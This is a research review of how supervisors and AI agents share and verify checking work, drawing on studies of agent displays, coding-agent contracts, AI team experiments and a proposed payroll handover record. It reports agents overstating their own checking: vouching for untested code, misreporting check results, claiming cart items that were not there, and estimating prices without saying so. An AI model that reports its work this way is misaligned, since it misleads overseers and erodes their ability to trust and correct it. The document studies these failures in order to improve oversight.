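In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find more errors when they can see more clearly what an agent has done. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that browses the web on a person's behalf.

In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps and shows screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, but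 the cart held only two.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different kinds of summary. Their most common reason for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The researchers also noted six participants who believed they had checked thoroughly but had missed relevant information. This is the closest either user study comes to showing that people overstate their own checking, but the observation comes from participants' comments, and the researchers did not compare it with a count of what each person had opened or read.

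The third study compared the existing display with a new one, which listed the requirements of the task, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence for each. Every participant judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely but had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and average ratings in the paper.

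| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that participants spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they spotted one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people find more of the wrong answers. Its slight advantage in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the existing display. With the new display, people were about 40 seconds faster when they spotted an error and more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, the difference in speed could be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes zero.

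Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too confident because the display marked requirements with green ticks. A tick meant that the agent's record showed the requirement as met, so if the record was wrong, the tick was too. A supervisor who receives a list of ticks from a payroll agent could likewise mistake the agent's claims for the results of an independent check.

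Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, someone could confirm every sum and still not notice that one price was a guess.

### Which findings show overstated checking?

The evidence that agents overstate their checking is stronger than the evidence that reviewers do.

| Finding | Does it show overstated checking done? | Other likely causes |
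|---|---|---|
| Agents vouched for code that never ran in its final form | Yes | The agent edited the code after its last test |
| Agents misreported the result of a check | Yes, they overstated what it had found | Incomplete or misread output |
| Agents treated a limited test as proof that everything worked | Only what the test covered | Weak evidence |
| Codex CLI claimed completion but failed the hidden tests | No, its own tests had passed | Conflicting instructions |
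| Programmers were confident about code with silent defects | No, they were rating the code | General checks, limited skill, low stakes |
| Reviewers believed they had been thorough but missed information | Possibly | Long records, trust in a reasonable process |
| Reviewers were more confident with the new display | No, they were rating their judgment of the answer | Trust in the agent's record, limited time |

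The difference between agents and people is partly because logs capture an agent's checks better than a person's reading and thinking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who left it in. A log of only keystrokes and test runs would have missed some of the most useful checking.

It is also unclear how often an agent's false claim misleads the person who receives it, because Yang and colleagues know only of the claims that users challenged. They suggest following reports through review and release to see which claims people rely on and whether false ones spread into later work.

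## Who is assigned the checking, and what makes the assignment clear?

The terms for coding agents mostly make users responsible for reviewing the output, but they do not divide up the individual checks or assign any to the agent. Reminding people of this responsibility has not clearly led them to check more. In teams made up only of AI agents, giving one agent both the job of checking the whole program and the authority to fix it helped on one of two programming tasks.

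### What the contracts assign

GitHub is a platform where programmers store code and review one another's changes. GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in the version in effect from 27 April 2026, include the sentence "You are responsible for reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use." Sourcegraph's *AI Terms of Use* (2026), which cover only enterprise licences granted before 15 February 2024, likewise make customers "solely responsible" for reviewing and validating what its coding tools produce.

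Farrag and Saber compared terms like these with product documentation for four prominent coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code). They collected 18 policy documents from seven providers. They selected the first 71 of their 121 documents by judgment, so they searched some companies' documentation more thoroughly than others'. They then added the other 50 by applying one rule to all four tools, taking from each company up to 16 pages whose web addresses contained words related to accountability.

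The duty to check depends partly on the type of customer. Farrag and Saber searched for 21 expressions that could state such a duty, and found nine of them in GitHub's terms for individual users. They also searched three documents that apply to customers with a volume licence, and found no explicit duty to check. General law may still impose one, and Farrag and Saber did not retrieve every document the licence refers to.

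They also list no such duty for Devin, but they relied on the website terms of its developer, Cognition. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* do make customers responsible for evaluating whether output suits their purpose, including where a person should review it.

None of these clauses assigns any checking to the agent. GitHub's section on AI features describes a system that receives input and returns output. It does not contain the word "agent", although Copilot can write a change and submit it for approval. The closest provision covers machine accounts, which carry out automated tasks, and says the account's owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

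Developers also set standards for the models themselves. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a published constitution. But a general standard of conduct cannot determine whether the agent or the supervisor will test the night shift, so the payroll office has to assign that test in the agent's instructions.

The contracts are equally general about when the checking should happen. Farrag and Saber searched all 18 policy documents for the names of nine steps in programming work, such as review, approval and deployment. No document used any of these names to refer to a programming step. "Approval" referred instead to matters such as approving a payment method.

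### What the software enforces

The platform's controls can assign a check more precisely. GitHub does not let its Copilot agent approve its own change or merge it (add it to the main program), and the person who asked for the change cannot approve it either. If the payroll office used Copilot and required an approval before every merge, someone other than the supervisor would have to give it.

Farrag and Saber identified 15 mechanisms that hold back work until a check takes place, and 13 of them are optional or can be bypassed. Even an active control may require very little. One GitHub control requires a person to click a button before automatic tests run on an agent's code, but the person can click it without reading the code.

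The software can also give a misleading impression of who has done the checking. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but one of its products can approve low-risk changes by itself, using criteria the user set earlier. The two can be legally consistent, since people can remain responsible for a job they delegate. But a supervisor who sees the approval could reasonably believe somebody has evaluated the change. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a similar option, off by default, for its AI reviewer.

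A written duty to check may differ from what the supervisor or the agent understands the duty to be. The contract may make the supervisor responsible for all 20 payroll checks, but the supervisor may feel responsible for only the six that concern the brief, and may never have seen the contract. Farrag and Saber assume that legal and purchasing staff read the terms, if anyone does, and that engineers read the documentation. The agent works from its instructions, which may assign it no checks.

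Records show little about how users carried out their duty to check. Farrag and Saber cite a study that examined 717 agent-written changes by hand. Among those that people merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer. People may still have read the others carefully, since reading leaves no trace.

The claim that no document describes a record of the user's checking also needs some caution, because later readers refuted five of Farrag and Saber's eight other claims that something was missing from the documentation.

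### Does it help to tell people that they are responsible?

Kupfer and colleagues tested this in their hiring experiment with 93 people, mostly psychology students. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that scored each applicant's suitability. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening pages about individual applicants, so the number of pages they opened was one measure of checking.

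A control group read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third group read instead that European data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

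The table gives the average number of detailed pages that each group opened and the number of suitable applicants they chose, out of five.

| Group | Pages, first job | Pages, second job | Suitable choices, first job | Suitable choices, second job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.3 | 8.4 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Told about errors | 15.2 | 14.8 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Told about responsibility | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

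People who knew about possible errors opened nearly twice as many pages as the control group, and the difference was statistically significant for the first job. For the second job, they opened significantly more of the interview transcripts one level deeper (2.3 versus 1.2).

The reminder of responsibility added about two pages, which could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the first job runs from four pages fewer to eight pages more, so a substantial benefit is still possible. People who received the reminder agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). A sense of duty may therefore make people more inclined to describe themselves as checkers without making them check much more.

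The warning's more specific instruction may explain why it worked and the responsibility reminder did not. The warning told people to check all relevant information, while the reminder told them only to verify the assessment. People in the control group may also have felt responsible already, since participants often expect researchers to judge their performance. These results therefore don't show that responsibility has no effect.

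Neither message clearly improved people's choices. Every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, so there was little room for improvement. Across the whole sample, people who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better (correlations of 0.49 and 0.34 for the two jobs), but more conscientious or capable participants may have done both.

### One owner or many?

Diffusion of responsibility can also occur when no people are involved. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each made up of a manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five models.

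In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program's safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught, which had to be at least 95%. It also had to keep the average cost of care to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so no program could meet both goals.

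Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the agents' working records for whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams, even though nine agents had the opportunity. Agents tended to stay within their own parts of the program. That can be sensible when someone else is responsible for the whole program, but nobody had that responsibility in these teams.

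In the second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. The safety score was the share of those articles that were not misinformation, and it conflicted with the goal of attracting readers. The next table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the safety score over an ordinary team, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
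| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and able to change any part of it. Adding this role brought teams up to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. Teams still did worse than a single agent when every programmer was told it was personally responsible for the whole program, or when programmers were told to report problems to the manager. Having agents review one another's work was unreliable on both tasks.

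Having only a lead made almost no difference on the news task, so naming an owner is not a general solution. Adding the specification produced the most reliable results across the two tasks, but these teams still scored below a single agent on the news task.

These scores measure how safe the program was, and a team can improve them without checking more. A program that treats more patients will catch more sepsis even if nobody tests it. The specification seems to have worked this way, because it raised the sepsis score without leading agents to test more. The lead's effect is more relevant to checking, because differences in testing, noticing problems and trying to fix them accounted for about three quarters of the lead's benefit on the sepsis task. This is a statistical association, since the researchers did not control those behaviours directly.

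The same gap could occur between a payroll supervisor and an agent, although they are a much smaller team and the experiments included only Claude models and no people. The agent could test the new overtime function well and the supervisor could read the brief carefully, without either of them running last month's full payroll.

### Can the recipient inspect the evidence?

Even when someone is clearly responsible for checking, whoever receives the work has to decide whether to believe that it was checked. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a tool for people who receive answers from web-browsing agents. It selects the pages the agent relied on, reopens them with the same searches and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. People can then change a filter or follow a link themselves.

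In the HANSEL user study, 14 people each examined eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and a simpler interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces included the agent's step-by-step log, and participants could accept or correct each answer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
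| Average time when the participant's final answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right final answers when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Right final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL saved people time and made the work feel less effortful. The small difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the increase in confidence was large and statistically significant. With HANSEL, participants still submitted a wrong answer in nine of the 28 cases where the agent had made a mistake. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested also made people more confident without helping them find more errors.

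Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected steps, without looking closely at whether those steps were right. In a separate test, HANSEL's selection of evidence missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant. A supervisor who looks only at evidence chosen by an agent, or by another model, may therefore never see the page that would reveal a mistake.

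### A handover record for the payroll change

The payroll office could combine these ideas in a record with one row for each of its 20 checks. The supervisor and the agent would agree on who owns each check before work starts, and fill in the other columns as they go. The table shows six invented rows as they would look when the agent returns version 3 of the program.

| Check | Owner | Run, and on which version? | Evidence | What remains |
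|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overtime rule matches the staff contract | Supervisor | Yes, on the final brief | Contract pays time and a half after 38 hours, as does the brief | Nothing |
| The rule covers part-time workers | Supervisor | No | None | Supervisor to ask the personnel office |
| Rounding of hours follows the contract | Supervisor | No | Brief gave no rule, so the agent rounded to the nearest 15 minutes | Supervisor to compare this with the contract |
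| Night shifts receive the right pay | Agent | Yes, on version 3 | Output of 12 tests, all passed | Agent to test a shift that runs into a new month |
| Old payslips stay the same | Agent | Yes, on version 2 | 200 payslips matched | Agent to repeat the check on version 3 |
| Last month's full payroll comes out right | Supervisor | Yes, on version 3 | Nine of ten payslips matched a calculation by hand | Agent to correct the tenth, supervisor to repeat the check |

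At this point, an agent could truthfully report that all its tests had passed, even though five of the six rows still need work. The rounding row also shows the supervisor that the agent chose the rule and that it wasn't part of the brief.

The owner column shows which checks both the supervisor and the agent have claimed and which neither has. If each takes on 12 of the 20 checks, at least four rows will have two names. If each takes on only eight, at least four will have none. The office can then decide who does those checks before anyone starts. Where it wants two independent checks, as it might for night-shift pay, it can create two rows and hide the first result from the second checker.

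The next two columns record the version checked and the result, which makes it harder to overstate the checking done. In the earlier example, the two sides claimed 21 checks but had run only 14, so the seven false claims would have had no version number or result to support them. The last column covers the checking still expected and names who is responsible for each unfinished item. The supervisor then has less reason to assume that the agent will deal with an item, and the agent's instructions can include every item assigned to it.

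Nobody seems to have tested this record as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Column | Misjudgment it guards against | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Both sides take on a check, or neither does | Experiments, with mixed results: Srinivasan and colleagues on AI teams, and Cymek on people who expected individual feedback |
| Run, and on which version? | A side counts a check it never ran, or ran on an older program | Reasoned proposal, based on known false reports |
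| Evidence | A side claims more than its check showed | One small experiment: Zhang and colleagues found faster checking but no clear gain in accuracy |
| What remains | Each side expects the other to finish the job | Reasoned proposal, with some support from doctors' handovers, where to-do items got through more often than other information |

The version column follows a principle from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which ties every test result to the exact version tested. Jarmak also treats an agent's own report as a sign that work is ready for verification, and counts the work as complete only once there is independent evidence. In the payroll record, the agent can therefore propose "nothing" for the last column, but the supervisor has to accept it.

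Other findings suggest small additions. GPT-5 was more critical of its own faulty code in a new conversation, so the agent could use one to judge what remains. Both sides should read the whole list, because considering a partner's contribution reduced overclaiming among people. The office could also use a measure like Douer and Meyer's to tell supervisors how much their decisions had changed the results over many handovers, though it is unclear whether this feedback would improve their checking.

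A record like this omits any check that nobody thought of. If the supervisor and the agent both misread the overtime rule in the same way, every row can look complete even though the program is wrong. Farrag and Saber also mention the objection that a compulsory record of checking shows compliance, not judgment. A supervisor in a hurry could write "yes" 20 times, but it is harder to invent the number of hours in the contract or the result of a hand calculation. The evidence column should therefore ask for something that a person learns only by doing the check. The office could also plant an occasional error to see whether anyone finds it.

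The office should store the record with the program. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's log keeps approvals for 180 days, and an employee might not notice an underpayment until after that.

No study has measured how long such a record takes, so these estimates are rough. Suppose the agent fills in its own 14 rows and the supervisor needs one minute for each of the other six. If agreeing on the owners takes ten minutes, the paperwork would take the supervisor about a quarter of an hour. Inspecting the agent's evidence for 14 rows would take longer, about 30 minutes at HANSEL's average of 130 seconds per answer, or 39 minutes at the speed of people who had only source links and the log. Both speeds come from inspecting web searches, and payroll tests could be quicker or slower to inspect.

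Not all of that time is extra, because the supervisor should be reviewing the agent's work anyway. But 45 minutes would be too long for a one-line correction. The office could keep the owner column for every change and ask for full evidence only for changes where a mistake would affect someone's pay, and for a few others chosen at random.
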